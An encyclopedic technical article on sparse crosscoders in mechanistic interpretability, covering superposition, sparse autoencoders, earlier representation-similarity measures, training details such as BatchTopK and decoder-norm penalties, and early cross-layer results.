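# Crosscoders: comparing features across the layers, inputs and versions of neural networks

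## Activations, features and earlier ways of comparing networks

A crosscoder is a tool for comparing the insides of neural networks. It uses one shared list of features to describe the numbers that a network computes at several places, such as its successive layers, or the numbers that two networks compute for the same text. Researchers can then check how strongly each feature appears in each place or network. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (October 2024). It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal mechanisms behind a network's behaviour, and combines earlier work on breaking a network's activity into parts that people can read with earlier work on measuring how alike two networks are.

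### Activations and superposition

A neural network processes an input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. An activation is the list that the network computes at one place for one input. A language model reads text in short pieces called tokens and computes a separate activation for each token at each layer. A site is any place from which a researcher takes activations.

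In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer reads a vector called the residual stream, computes something from it, and adds the result back to it. Whatever an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it, which is a good reason to look for the same concept at many layers.

Researchers usually look for concepts as directions in the space of activations, and compare two directions by their cosine similarity. This is the dot product of the two vectors (the sum of the products of their matching entries) divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

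Suppose a layer holds only two numbers, but the network must represent three concepts: French text, legal text and text about sport. It can assign each concept a direction of length 1 and space the three directions evenly around a circle.

- French: (1, 0)
- legal: (−0.5, 0.87)
- sport: (−0.5, −0.87)

Any two of the three directions have a cosine similarity of −0.5. A French text of strength 2 produces the activation (2, 0), whose dot products with these directions are 2, −1 and −1. Setting the negative values to zero leaves only French, at the right strength. A French legal text, with both concepts at strength 2, produces (1, 1.73), and the dot products become 1, 1 and −2. The positive values still identify the right two concepts, but at half their strength. If all three concepts are equally strong, their vectors cancel to (0, 0), and none of them can be detected.

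This arrangement is called superposition. The network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, along directions that are not at right angles. This works as long as few concepts occur together, but it makes the numbers hard to interpret one at a time. In the example, the first number is 1 for French and −0.5 for both of the other concepts, so it does not stand for any single concept.

### Sparse autoencoders

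A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the concept directions from the activations alone. It is a small network with two parts, an encoder and a decoder:

f = ReLU(E a + b)

â = D f + c

Here a is the activation from the network under study, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The encoder matrix E and the offset b turn a into f, which usually has many more entries than a, one for each feature. The decoder matrix D and the offset c then turn f into â, an approximation of a. Each feature has a feature activation fᵢ, which changes from input to input, and a fixed decoder direction dᵢ, which is a column of D. When the feature fires, it adds dᵢ multiplied by fᵢ to the reconstruction.

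Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following loss small over many activations:

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which drives most feature activations to zero; the constant λ sets its strength. Each activation is multiplied by the length ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every feature activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction. This is the one-site case of the loss that Lindsey and colleagues use for crosscoders.

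In the three-concept example, the activation (2, 0) can be written as French at strength 2, or as French at strength 3 plus legal and sport at strength 1 each, because the three directions sum to zero. Both descriptions reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the penalty is 2λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so training favors the first, which has only one active feature. As a side effect, the penalty also weakens the French feature. When λ is above zero, the total loss is lowest with French at 2 − λ/2 rather than 2, because reducing the strength slightly below 2 lowers the penalty more than it raises the reconstruction error.

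In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace SAEs to decades of research on sparse coding and dictionary learning, and note that by mid-2024 researchers could use them to extract features from models with billions of parameters. An ordinary SAE, however, covers only one site in a network. SAEs trained on two different layers produce separate lists of features in unrelated orders, and randomness in training can make them divide the same activity into different features. Researchers can in principle match the lists afterwards, but doing so is awkward.

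### Comparing whole representations

Much of the earlier work on comparing networks compared whole representations, meaning all the activations of one layer over a set of inputs, rather than features. If two networks start from different random weights, the first neuron in one need not correspond to the first neuron in the other, so comparing neurons by position is pointless. Every method therefore has to decide which changes of coordinates to ignore, such as reordering the neurons.

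*How Can I Know What You Think?* (Laakso and Cottrell, 1998) answered a philosophical argument by Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore. Fodor and Lepore had argued that if meaning is a position in a network's activation space, nobody could establish that two networks share a meaning, because nobody could establish that the axes of their spaces mean the same thing. Laakso and Cottrell replied that the axes do not matter. For m inputs, they computed the m(m − 1)/2 distances between pairs of activations in each network, then correlated the two lists. Shifting, rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling either space does not change the result, and the two spaces can have different numbers of dimensions.

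They tried this on small networks that sorted light measurements into five colours, with four different ways of encoding the input. Networks with the same encoding but different starting weights correlated above 0.87. Correlations across three of the encodings stayed above 0.8, but this is less striking because those encodings were already similar before any network processed them. Two were almost perfectly correlated, and the third correlated with both at about 0.6. The fourth encoding was nearly unrelated to the rest, so it gave a harder test, and correlations there were somewhat lower. Neuroscientists use a closely related method, representational similarity analysis, to compare brains with artificial networks. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues show how it can lead to wrong conclusions about mechanism.

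A second approach aligns the two spaces before comparing them. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) does this with singular vector canonical correlation analysis, which treats each neuron as the vector of its responses over a dataset. The method first keeps the directions that account for 99% of each layer's variance and drops the rest as mostly noise. It then finds a weighted mix of neurons in each layer so that the two mixes correlate as highly as possible, then the next best pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The similarity score is the average of these correlations. The score stays the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates, including one that stretches some directions and squeezes others, provided that the first step keeps the same directions.

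That turned out to be too much to ignore. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proved that a score with this property cannot tell representations apart once a layer has at least as many independent directions as there are inputs in the comparison. With that many dimensions, a linear map can carry any arrangement of points onto any other. They proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) in its place. Let X hold one network's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, let Y hold the other's, and subtract the mean from each column. In its linear form,

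CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) gives the formula a geometric reading: each network yields a table of how similar every pair of inputs is, and CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables. It ignores shifts, rotations, reflections, reorderings of the neurons and uniform scaling, but not the stretching of single directions.

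Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten image networks with the same ten-layer design but different starting weights. Each layer in one network should be most similar to the layer at the same depth in another. Linear CKA identified the matching layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 15.1% for the best version of SVCCA. On transformers, the gap was far smaller, and all the measures found matching layers fairly often. Linear CKA has become the de facto standard in machine learning, according to The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*.

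Model stitching compares networks by experiment rather than with a formula. In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) joined the lower layers of one image network to the upper layers of another through a small trainable stitching layer, and checked whether the hybrid performed as well as the originals. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) defined the stitching penalty as the hybrid's loss with the best available stitching layer, minus the loss of the network that supplied the upper layers. The type of stitching layer determines which differences the penalty ignores, such as the order of neurons if the layer can only reorder them, or any invertible linear change if it can apply any linear map.

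Stitching is also unaffected by anything the upper layers do not use. Bansal and colleagues give the example of adding 1,000 coordinates of random noise to a representation. This lowers CKA even though the useful information is unchanged, while a stitching layer can discard the noise. The two methods can also give very different results on real networks. When Bansal and colleagues compared a network that had learned its features without labels with one that had learned from labels, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, but the stitching penalty never exceeded 3%.

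However, a low penalty is weaker evidence of a match than it seems. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that small networks could reach high accuracy even when the stitch fed a layer's output into a much earlier layer of another network. They suspect that the stitching layer produces a different representation from the one the upper layers normally receive, but one that happens to give similar results.

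None of these scores identifies the concept on which two networks differ. Suppose one network has 100 unrelated concepts of equal variance, each on its own neuron, and a second network lacks one of them. Their CKA score is √(99/100), or about 0.995, whichever concept is missing. If the missing concept is rare, and so contributes less variance, the score is even closer to 1. The average canonical correlation, without the trimming step, does not detect the difference at all. It is taken over the 99 directions of the smaller layer, which all have a perfect match in the larger one, so it equals 1. The distance method spreads the effect of the missing concept across thousands of pairwise distances. With stitching, accuracy drops only if the task needs the missing concept, and the drop does not show which concept is missing.

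A researcher could inspect the pairs of matched directions that SVCCA finds before it averages their correlations. But the directions within each layer are uncorrelated with one another, so there can be no more of them than the layer has dimensions. A layer in superposition represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so researchers need a larger set of features to identify what differs.

### One dictionary for every layer

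Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, built such a list three years before crosscoders. They worked on BERT, a language model with 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers. Since each layer adds to a running sum, they reasoned, the activation at any layer should be a mixture of things written at that layer and at all the layers below it, and one dictionary ought to serve them all. They pooled the activations from every layer and learned to write each one as

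x = Φα + noise

where the columns of Φ are the dictionary's directions and α lists how much of each direction is present. No entry of α may be negative, and an L1 penalty keeps most of them at zero. There is no trained encoder; an optimisation procedure works out α afresh for every activation. A limit on the length of the columns does the job that ‖dᵢ‖ does in the SAE loss.

The dictionary does not record which layer an activation came from. To find where a feature matters, Yun and colleagues averaged its 1,000 largest values at each layer and plotted the averages against depth. Most of the curves were smooth. Features that peaked early and faded slowly tended to mark the meaning of a single word, while those that rose towards the later layers marked longer patterns. One feature picks out measurements followed by a conversion in brackets, such as a length in inches and then in centimetres.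 None of its 200 strongest examples fitted that description at layers 4 and 6, but 64.5% did at layer 8 and 95.5% at layer 10.

Their best-documented feature concerns the word "left". At the input to the first layer, it fires on "left" in any sense, such as the left hand, the left wing of a party, or a man who left his family. By layer 4, the examples that activate it most strongly all use "left" as a verb meaning "departed". Yun and colleagues used only the feature's activation at that layer to separate the verb from other uses in a hand-labelled collection of texts. They scored 96.5 on the F1 measure, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. A version of BERT trained to label parts of speech scored 96.3. The comparison somewhat favours the feature because its classifier had only one word to learn, but the result leaves little doubt that the feature distinguishes the verb from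 other uses.

This method is built to treat features at two layers as the same feature when they have the same direction. With crosscoders, Lindsey and colleagues instead count a feature as the same when it fires on the same inputs, and let its direction differ from layer to layer.

The two criteria can give opposite answers. Suppose a concept lies along (1, 0) at one layer and a later layer moves it to (0, 1). The cosine similarity of the two directions is 0, so a single dictionary needs two entries, and its curves will show one feature fading as another appears. A crosscoder can describe the same change with one feature that has two decoder directions. The reverse happens with the word "left", where the direction stays fixed while the inputs that activate it narrow from every use of the word to the verb alone. Yun and colleagues treat this as one feature that becomes more specific with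 depth, but the early and late features are different judging by the inputs that activate them.

Matching features by direction fails wherever a network changes the direction that represents a concept, which Lindsey and colleagues found to be common. Matching them by inputs can merge two different concepts that always occur together in the data, and its results depend on which data the researcher chose.

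### Groups, orbits, invariance and equivariance

A crosscoder can compare layers, models, or transformed copies of one input, such as a picture and its rotations. The terms used to describe transformed copies come from the mathematics of symmetry.

A square image can be rotated by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270° and still fill the same square. Any two of these rotations in succession are equivalent to one of the four. For example, 180° followed by 270° is 450°, which is the same as 90°. The rotation by 0° changes nothing, and each rotation can be undone by one in the set, as 270° undoes 90°. A set of transformations with these properties is a group. The orbit of an image is the set of all images that the group can turn it into. Most images have an orbit of four, but a horizontal bar across the centre has an orbit of two, because a half turn leaves it unchanged, and a centred disc has an orbit of one.

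Suppose a layer computes four numbers, which measure the strength of a bright band along the top, right, bottom and left of an image. An image with a band along the top gives (5, 0, 0, 0). Rotating it 90° clockwise gives (0, 5, 0, 0). For any image, this rotation moves the first three numbers one place to the right and the last number to the front. The layer is equivariant, meaning that its output changes in a predictable way when the input does. The sum of the four numbers is invariant, meaning that it doesn't change. It is 5 before and after the rotation, so it can't be used to tell where the band is.

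Lenc and Vedaldi state this formally. Write φ(x) for the representation of an image x, and gx for the image after the transformation g. The representation is equivariant with g if there is a map M, the same for every image, such that

φ(gx) ≈ M φ(x)

and invariant if M can be the map that changes nothing. The requirement that one map serve every image is what gives the definition its force. Suppose the layer computed only the first of the four numbers, for the band along the top. A picture with a band on top goes from 5 to 0 under a clockwise quarter turn. A picture with bands on the top and the left goes from 5 to 5, because the left band arrives at the top. No single map can send 5 to both values, so this layer is neither invariant nor equivariant. Lenc and Vedaldi also ask that M be simple, ideally linear, since the layers that follow have to work with the result.

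In practice the match is often approximate. Lenc and Vedaldi's example is the histogram of oriented gradients, a hand-designed description of an image that counts edge orientations in small cells. A mirror flip only reorders its entries, so the equation holds exactly. A 90° rotation fits less well, because most versions sort orientations into nine evenly spaced bins, and the rotation does not map these bins onto themselves. Lenc and Vedaldi learned M from data for convolutional image networks, and found that a simple linear map was enough for flips and rotations in most layers.

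"Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence" describes the relation between two networks in almost the same way as the relation between an image's activations and those of its rotated copy. It calls representations φ and φ′ equivalent if some map E gives φ′(x) ≈ E φ(x) for every image x, and it uses a stitching layer to find E. The only difference is whether the second set of activations comes from a second network or from a rotated image. The four copies in an image's orbit can therefore serve as four sites, just as four layers of a network can.

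## How a crosscoder is trained

A crosscoder is trained the same way whether its sites are layers, models or rotated copies of an image. The open code in *crosscoder model diff replication*, which Kissane and colleagues released in October 2024, shows the procedure at a realistic size. It trains one crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The base version has only learned to continue text, and Google trained the chat version further to answer users. The two sites are the middle layer of each version.

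### Collecting and scaling the activations

Each training example is a set of activations for the same token, one from each site. When the sites are layers, a single run of the network produces all of these activations. When the sites are models, both models must be run on the same text, and each token in one model's input must have a counterpart in the other's.

The Gemma code uses 400 million tokens of general text and chat conversations, in sequences of 1,024 tokens. It drops the first token of each sequence, which marks the start of the text, because activations there tend to be abnormally large. It then stores about half a million pairs of activations at a time and shuffles them. Without shuffling, a training batch of 4,096 pairs would come from only about four sequences.

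Activations also differ in length from site to site, sometimes greatly. If their typical length is 10 at one layer and 100 at another, an error of 10% at each gives squared errors of 1 and 100, so the second layer would dominate training. Lindsey and colleagues therefore normalise each layer separately. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) do the same in *Gemma Scope 2*, a large release of SAEs and related tools for Google's Gemma 3 models, dividing the activations at each layer by a constant that makes their average squared length 1. The Gemma 2 code scales each model's activations to an average length of 48, the square root of 2,304, which is how many numbers each activation contains. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version that first subtracts the mean activation.

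When the sites are two models, separate scaling has the drawback of hiding any overall difference in the length of their activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that the Gemma chat model has longer activations than the base model, so the shared features in their crosscoders had somewhat longer decoder directions on the chat side. Dividing each model's activations by their average length would remove most of that difference.

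### One set of feature activations

The encoder has a separate matrix for each site. Each matrix turns its site's activation into a list of contributions, one for every feature. The crosscoder adds these lists together, and only then sets negative totals to zero:

f = ReLU(Σₛ Eₛ aₛ + b)

Here aₛ is the activation at site s, Eₛ is the encoder matrix for that site, and b is a single offset for the whole crosscoder. The result f holds one activation per feature, however many sites there are. A separate decoder for each site then rebuilds that site's activation from the same f:

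âₛ = Dₛ f + cₛ

Column i of Dₛ is the decoder direction of feature i at site s, written dₛ,ᵢ below.

For example, suppose French text lies along the direction (1, 0) at site 1 and (0, 1) at site 2. If the French signal has strength 2, the activations are (2, 0) and (0, 2). Suppose a feature has encoder weights (0.5, 0) for site 1 and (0, 0.5) for site 2. Each site contributes 1, so the feature's activation is 1 + 1 = 2. Multiplying 2 by the feature's decoder directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), reconstructs both activations exactly.

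If only site 1 represents a French text as French, the activations are (2, 0) and (0, 0). The feature activation drops to 1, and the reconstructions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both are wrong because the feature cannot be active at one site and inactive at the other.

Two features can reconstruct both sites perfectly on both texts. One reads only site 2 and writes to both sites. The other computes the French strength at site 1 minus the French strength at site 2, and writes only to site 1. Their activations are 2 and 0 on the first text, and 0 and 2 on the second. The second feature is exclusive to site 1 even though it reads both sites. A feature is shared or exclusive depending on where it writes, so researchers look for exclusive features in the decoders.

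Training adjusts all the encoders and decoders to make this loss small:

loss = Σₛ ‖aₛ − âₛ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (Σₛ ‖dₛ,ᵢ‖)

This is the SAE loss, with the squared errors and the decoder lengths summed over all sites. Lindsey and colleagues omit λ from the formula, although they used a fixed penalty coefficient in their experiments. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) includes it.

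### Summed norms or a joint norm

Apart from the penalty, a crosscoder is an ordinary SAE. Minder and colleagues show that an SAE trained on the two Gemma activations, joined end to end into one vector of 4,608 numbers, computes the same features and reconstructions as a crosscoder with the same weights. In its penalty, the SAE would multiply each feature activation by the joint norm, √(‖d₁‖² + ‖d₂‖²), which is the length of the whole joined decoder vector. A crosscoder normally uses the sum ‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖ instead.

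The table gives the penalty for a feature activation of 1, with λ also set to 1.

| Decoder norms at the two sites | Penalty with the sum | Penalty with the joint norm |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 |
| Two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 | 2 |

The features in the first two rows have the same joint norm, but the sum is 41% larger for the one that spreads its length over both sites, so only the sum favours exclusive features. The last two rows compare two ways of describing a concept that both sites contain at full strength. The joint norm penalises one shared feature less than two exclusive ones, while the sum penalises both descriptions equally.

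The penalties also differ in how they treat a decoder direction that is already short. Suppose a feature has norm 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model. Shortening the base direction slightly reduces the penalty by λ per unit of length under the sum, but by only about a tenth of that under the joint norm. As the base norm approaches zero, this reduction disappears under the joint norm but stays the same under the sum, so the sum can push a small norm to exactly zero. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that summing the norms produces exclusive features and that a joint norm does not. The sum can also erase a weak direction that the base model uses, which is one reason later tests found that many apparently exclusive features were not exclusive.

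Mishra-Sharma and colleagues point out that a shared feature incurs the penalty twice but also reduces the error twice. The sum therefore does not make a crosscoder prefer exclusive features overall. If a feature removes an error of 1 at each site where it is useful, and the penalty is 0.4 per site, an exclusive feature lowers the loss by 0.6 and a shared one by 1.2. When the dictionary has too few features for all the concepts, as is usual with real models, training tends to fill it with shared features first.

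Lindsey and colleagues' second reason for choosing the sum was to compare a crosscoder's loss with the combined loss of separate SAEs, one for each layer. For a feature with norm 1 at each of 18 layers, the sum is 18, the same as the total for 18 SAE features with norm 1. The joint norm is √18, or about 4.2, so using it would give the crosscoder a lower loss merely because the norms are combined differently. They recommend considering the joint norm when neither this comparison nor finding exclusive features matters, since it gives a better balance between reconstruction error and the total number of active features. All the experiments in their paper used the sum.

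### BatchTopK

The L1 penalty controls sparsity indirectly. A researcher chooses λ, trains the crosscoder, and finds out afterwards how many features are active on a typical token. The penalty also shrinks the activations of the features that remain active, as it did with the French feature in the SAE example.

BatchTopK sets the number directly. Minder and colleagues adapted it to crosscoders from earlier work on SAEs, in four steps:

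1. Compute the feature activations for every token in a batch with the usual encoder formula.
2. Multiply each one by the sum of that feature's decoder norms.
3. Keep the k × n largest of these weighted values, where n is the number of tokens in the batch, and set all other feature activations to zero.
4. Rebuild the activations from the original, unweighted values of those that remain.

With k = 100 and a batch of 4,096 tokens, 409,600 feature activations remain. The limit applies to the batch as a whole, so a complicated token can use 150 features if simpler ones use fewer than 100.

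The weighting in the second step makes the ranking reflect how much a feature adds to the reconstructions. A feature with activation 3 and decoder norms of 0.5 at both sites scores 3 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 3. One with activation 2 and norms of 1 scores 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 and ranks higher, even though its activation is smaller. As in the SAE loss, the weighting also removes any advantage from rescaling a feature's activation and decoder vectors without changing their product.

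If features were still ranked within a batch after training, the features that a sentence activates would depend on which other sentences were in the batch. Minder and colleagues therefore switch to a fixed threshold. They take the smallest weighted value among the features kept in each training batch, and average these values over many batches. When they apply the trained crosscoder to new text, a feature is active if its weighted value exceeds this average.

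Features that are never selected stop learning, since they have no effect on the reconstruction. To bring these "dead" features back into use, the training loss includes an extra term, usually with a weight of 1/32, that trains up to 512 of them to predict the part of the activations that the active features did not reconstruct.

Without the L1 penalty, training no longer penalises large feature activations or long decoder directions in themselves. It therefore no longer pushes a feature's base norm to zero if the feature helps even slightly to reconstruct the base model's activations. BatchTopK also breaks the tie in the last two rows of the table in favour of the shared feature, because one shared feature uses one of the available places and two exclusive features use two.

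But BatchTopK has its own bias, toward shared features. Minder and colleagues compare a shared feature that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each of two models with an exclusive one that lowers it by 1.0 in a single model. BatchTopK adds the reductions across models, so it ranks the shared feature higher, at 1.2 to 1.0, although the exclusive one matters more to the model that has it. When they selected features separately for each model, more features looked exclusive to the chat model, but no more passed their tests for exclusivity. Ranking by the joint norm instead of the sum brought no improvement either.

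Neel Nanda's code *Crosscoders* trains a crosscoder across the layers of the language model GPT-2 Small. In its notes, he wrote that he expected rules that keep the largest activations to work better than the L1 penalty, but that they might remove the incentive to confine a feature to a few layers.

The change improves reconstruction. Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. The L1 crosscoder explained 76.5% of the variance in the activations with about 110 active features per token, while the BatchTopK crosscoder explained 81.5% with 100.

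Several recent projects have dropped the L1 penalty. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) uses BatchTopK. *fmxcoders* (2026) uses only the reconstruction error as the crosscoder loss and makes the code sparse with TopK or BatchTopK. TopK, the simpler rule, keeps k features for each input separately. McDougall and colleagues use JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each feature and sets any activation below it to zero. Their penalty grows with the squared gap between the number of active features and a target. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) still uses a small L1 penalty, combined with a TopK limit of 400 features.

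### Which layers a feature reads and writes

The encoder formula above lets every feature read every site. This is a sensible choice when the sites are two models, since neither comes before the other. Layers do have an order, and a feature that reads them all can use information from layer 10 to rebuild layer 1, which the network computed earlier. Lindsey and colleagues distinguish three designs:

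- **Acausal:** each feature reads all the layers and writes to all of them.
- **Weakly causal:** each feature reads one layer and writes to that layer and later ones.
- **Strictly causal:** each feature reads one layer and writes only to things that the network computes afterwards.

Suppose a network recognises a text as legal only at layer 10. An acausal crosscoder may represent this with a feature that is active across all layers, perhaps with a very short decoder direction at the early ones. A weakly causal feature that reads layer 10 has no decoder direction at layers 1 to 9, so it cannot give the impression that the recognition happened earlier.

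One strictly causal design is the cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the outputs of the MLPs at that layer and all later ones. An MLP is the part of a transformer layer that processes each token on its own. It computes its output after reading the residual stream, so predicting the output at the same layer is still strictly causal.

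The causal designs are mainly useful for tracing how one feature leads to another. Lindsey and colleagues imagine a network in which two features are present at five successive layers and combine to form a third that is present at the last three. Separate SAEs would learn 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 features, most of them copies of a feature from an earlier layer, while an ideal crosscoder would learn three. If a feature computed at layer 1 influences another at layer 10, a researcher can draw a single link between them and skip the copies in between.

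Because of this shortcut, the simplified diagram probably differs from the real chain of causes. The network itself passed the information through the intermediate layers, and something there may have altered it. Strictly causal crosscoders in this basic form also cannot capture what attention layers compute, because attention moves information between tokens, while each crosscoder feature reads the activations of a single token. Lindsey and colleagues suggest recording how strongly each token attends to the others in a given text, holding those strengths fixed, and treating the rest of the attention computation as linear.

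### Relative decoder norm

After training, a researcher compares the lengths of a feature's decoder directions to find out where it matters. The Gemma replication code uses the chat model's share of the total:

relative decoder norm = ‖d_chat‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

A value near 1 means the feature is exclusive to the chat model, a value near 0 means it is exclusive to the base model, and 0.5 means the two norms are equal. With more than two sites, each site's share is its norm divided by the sum of the norms at all sites. If a feature had equal norms at 18 layers, each layer's share would be 1/18.

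Minder and colleagues use a different formula, which divides by the larger of the two norms:

½ (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

The two agree at 0, 0.5 and 1, but nowhere else.

| Base norm | Chat norm | Share of the sum | Formula with the larger norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

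Minder and colleagues classify a feature as exclusive to the chat model if it scores 0.9 or higher. Under their formula, the feature's base norm can then be up to a fifth of its chat norm. If the score were instead the chat norm's share of the sum of the two norms, the same cut-off would allow a base norm of up to a ninth of the chat norm.

The cut-offs vary too. The Gemma replication code treats features between 0.3 and 0.7 as shared, so one norm can be up to 2.3 times the other. Minder and colleagues use 0.4 to 0.6, which under their formula allows a ratio of only up to 1.25. For exclusive features, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues require a value above 0.95 or below 0.05. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* fits new cut-offs to the distribution of norms in each training run. *Delta-Crosscoder* reverses the scale, so values near 1 indicate features of the base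 model. Two papers may therefore report different numbers of exclusive features for similar crosscoders.

A relative norm of 0.5 also doesn't show whether the two decoder vectors point in the same direction. Researchers measure that separately with the cosine similarity between the vectors.

### Cost and practical settings

A crosscoder with F features over L layers, each with d-dimensional activations, has 2LdF weights, because every feature needs d encoder weights and d decoder weights at each layer. One SAE with F features has 2dF weights. Lindsey and colleagues therefore estimate that training an acausal crosscoder takes as much compute as training L separate SAEs with F features each.

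But the SAEs would contain L × F features between them. With only F features in total, they would take 1/L as much compute as the crosscoder. A crosscoder therefore has to get much more out of each feature to justify the extra compute. In their first experiment, on an 18-layer model, Lindsey and colleagues tested whether it does.

The Gemma crosscoder has 16,384 features, about seven for each of the 2,304 numbers in an activation. With two sites, this comes to about 151 million weights. *crosscoder model diff replication* trains them with these settings:

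| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Training steps | About 97,700, with 4,096 pairs of activations each |
| Learning rate | 0.00005, falling steadily to zero over the last 20% of training |
| L1 coefficient λ | 2, rising from zero over the first 5% of training |
| Initial length of each decoder direction | 0.08 |
| Initial encoder | A copy of the decoder, transposed |

The value of λ means little without the scale of the activations. Halving the length of every activation divides the squared error by four but the penalty by only two, so λ must be halved to keep the same balance between them. A λ of 2 on activations of length 48 corresponds to a λ of about 0.04 on activations of length 1.

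A bad initial length for the decoder directions can ruin a training run. Nanda first gave the decoder direction at each layer a length of 0.1, which "went terribly", and later suggested 0.1 for all of a feature's directions joined together. With 12 layers, directions of length 0.1 have a joint length of about 0.35. The Gemma crosscoder has only two sites, so its directions of length 0.08 have a joint length of 0.11, close to his suggestion. No single value works for every crosscoder. When Minder and colleagues trained a BatchTopK crosscoder on Llama 3.1 8B, they had to reduce the initial lengths from 1.0 to 0.3 before training would converge. They also lowered k from 1,000 to 200 over the first 5,000 steps, to keep features from dying early.

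Crosscoders vary widely in size. Minder and colleagues used 73,728 features for the same pair of Gemma models, more than four times as many as the replication used. At the small end, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* trained crosscoders with 8,192 features on about three million tokens and repeated the training from three random starting points.

Weakly causal crosscoders need more computation and memory as the number of layers grows. If every layer has its own F features, those at the first layer need decoder directions for all L layers, those at the second need them for L − 1, and so on. Four layers require 10 blocks of decoder weights, and 18 layers require 171. McDougall and colleagues use sparse kernels, routines that skip inactive features, so that computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square. The weights still take up memory,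 so the team divides them among many processors.

The Gemma 3 crosscoders each cover only four layers, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through the network. Each Gemma 3 model, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, has versions with between about 64,000 and one million features and a target of 50 or 150 active features per token.

To save training time, McDougall and colleagues start from SAEs already trained on single layers. Simply joining these SAEs filled the crosscoder with duplicates, because several layers often had a feature for much the same concept. They now select features starting from the earliest layer, and each time they select one, they rule out the most similar features in the later SAEs. They measure similarity by the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder direction and the later feature's encoder weights. The selected features are more active than the final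 target allows, so they start training with a higher target and lower it over 50,000 steps. The decoder directions stay fairly similar to their starting values throughout, which suggests that the single-layer SAEs had already found much of what the crosscoder needed.

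## First results across the layers of one network, October 2024

Lindsey and colleagues expected to find features that span many layers, because several layers may compute a concept together, or one layer may compute it and the residual stream may carry it through the rest of the network. They tested the idea on an 18-layer transformer and presented the results as preliminary, comparable to a talk at a lab meeting.

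### Concepts that layers share

Lindsey and colleagues call the first possibility cross-layer superposition. In ordinary superposition, several neurons in one layer jointly represent a concept. Every layer adds its output to the same running sum, the residual stream, so those neurons could also be in different layers. Suppose recognising a legal text takes one step and four neurons that all read the same earlier features. Two of the neurons could be in layer 5 and two in layer 6. If each pair adds the concept at strength 1, the residual stream holds it at strength 2 after layer 6, as it would if all four neurons were in one wide layer. A dictionary trained on the output of either layer alone would capture only half of the concept's strength. They think such splitting is natural when a network has more layers than a computation has steps.

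The second possibility is that concepts persist from one layer to the next. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) found that activations at adjacent layers had higher cosine similarity in larger models. SAEs trained on neighbouring layers should therefore find many of the same concepts.

This repetition complicates any diagram of how features cause one another. In Lindsey and colleagues' example of two features that persist through five layers and combine into a third, the MLPs at the third and fourth layers do the combining, and feature 3 is active only when features 1 and 2 both are. Separate SAEs and an ideal crosscoder would give these diagrams:

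| | Separate SAEs | Ideal crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 | 3 |
| Links from a feature to its copy at the next layer | 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 | 0 |
| Links from features 1 and 2 to feature 3 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 |

Most links in the first diagram show only that a feature is still present in a later layer. The crosscoder diagram omits these links, but it also doesn't show that the network built feature 3 in two stages.

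### One crosscoder against 18 SAEs

Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream at all 18 layers, and a separate SAE on each layer. For each compute budget, they tried different numbers of features and training steps and kept the best combination.

With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss than the separate SAEs because it shares features across layers. A concept present at all 18 layers takes up 18 dictionary entries in the separate SAEs but only one in the crosscoder, which can use the other 17 for different concepts. The penalty sums a persistent feature's decoder norms over all the layers, so the lower loss doesn't come from counting that feature only once.

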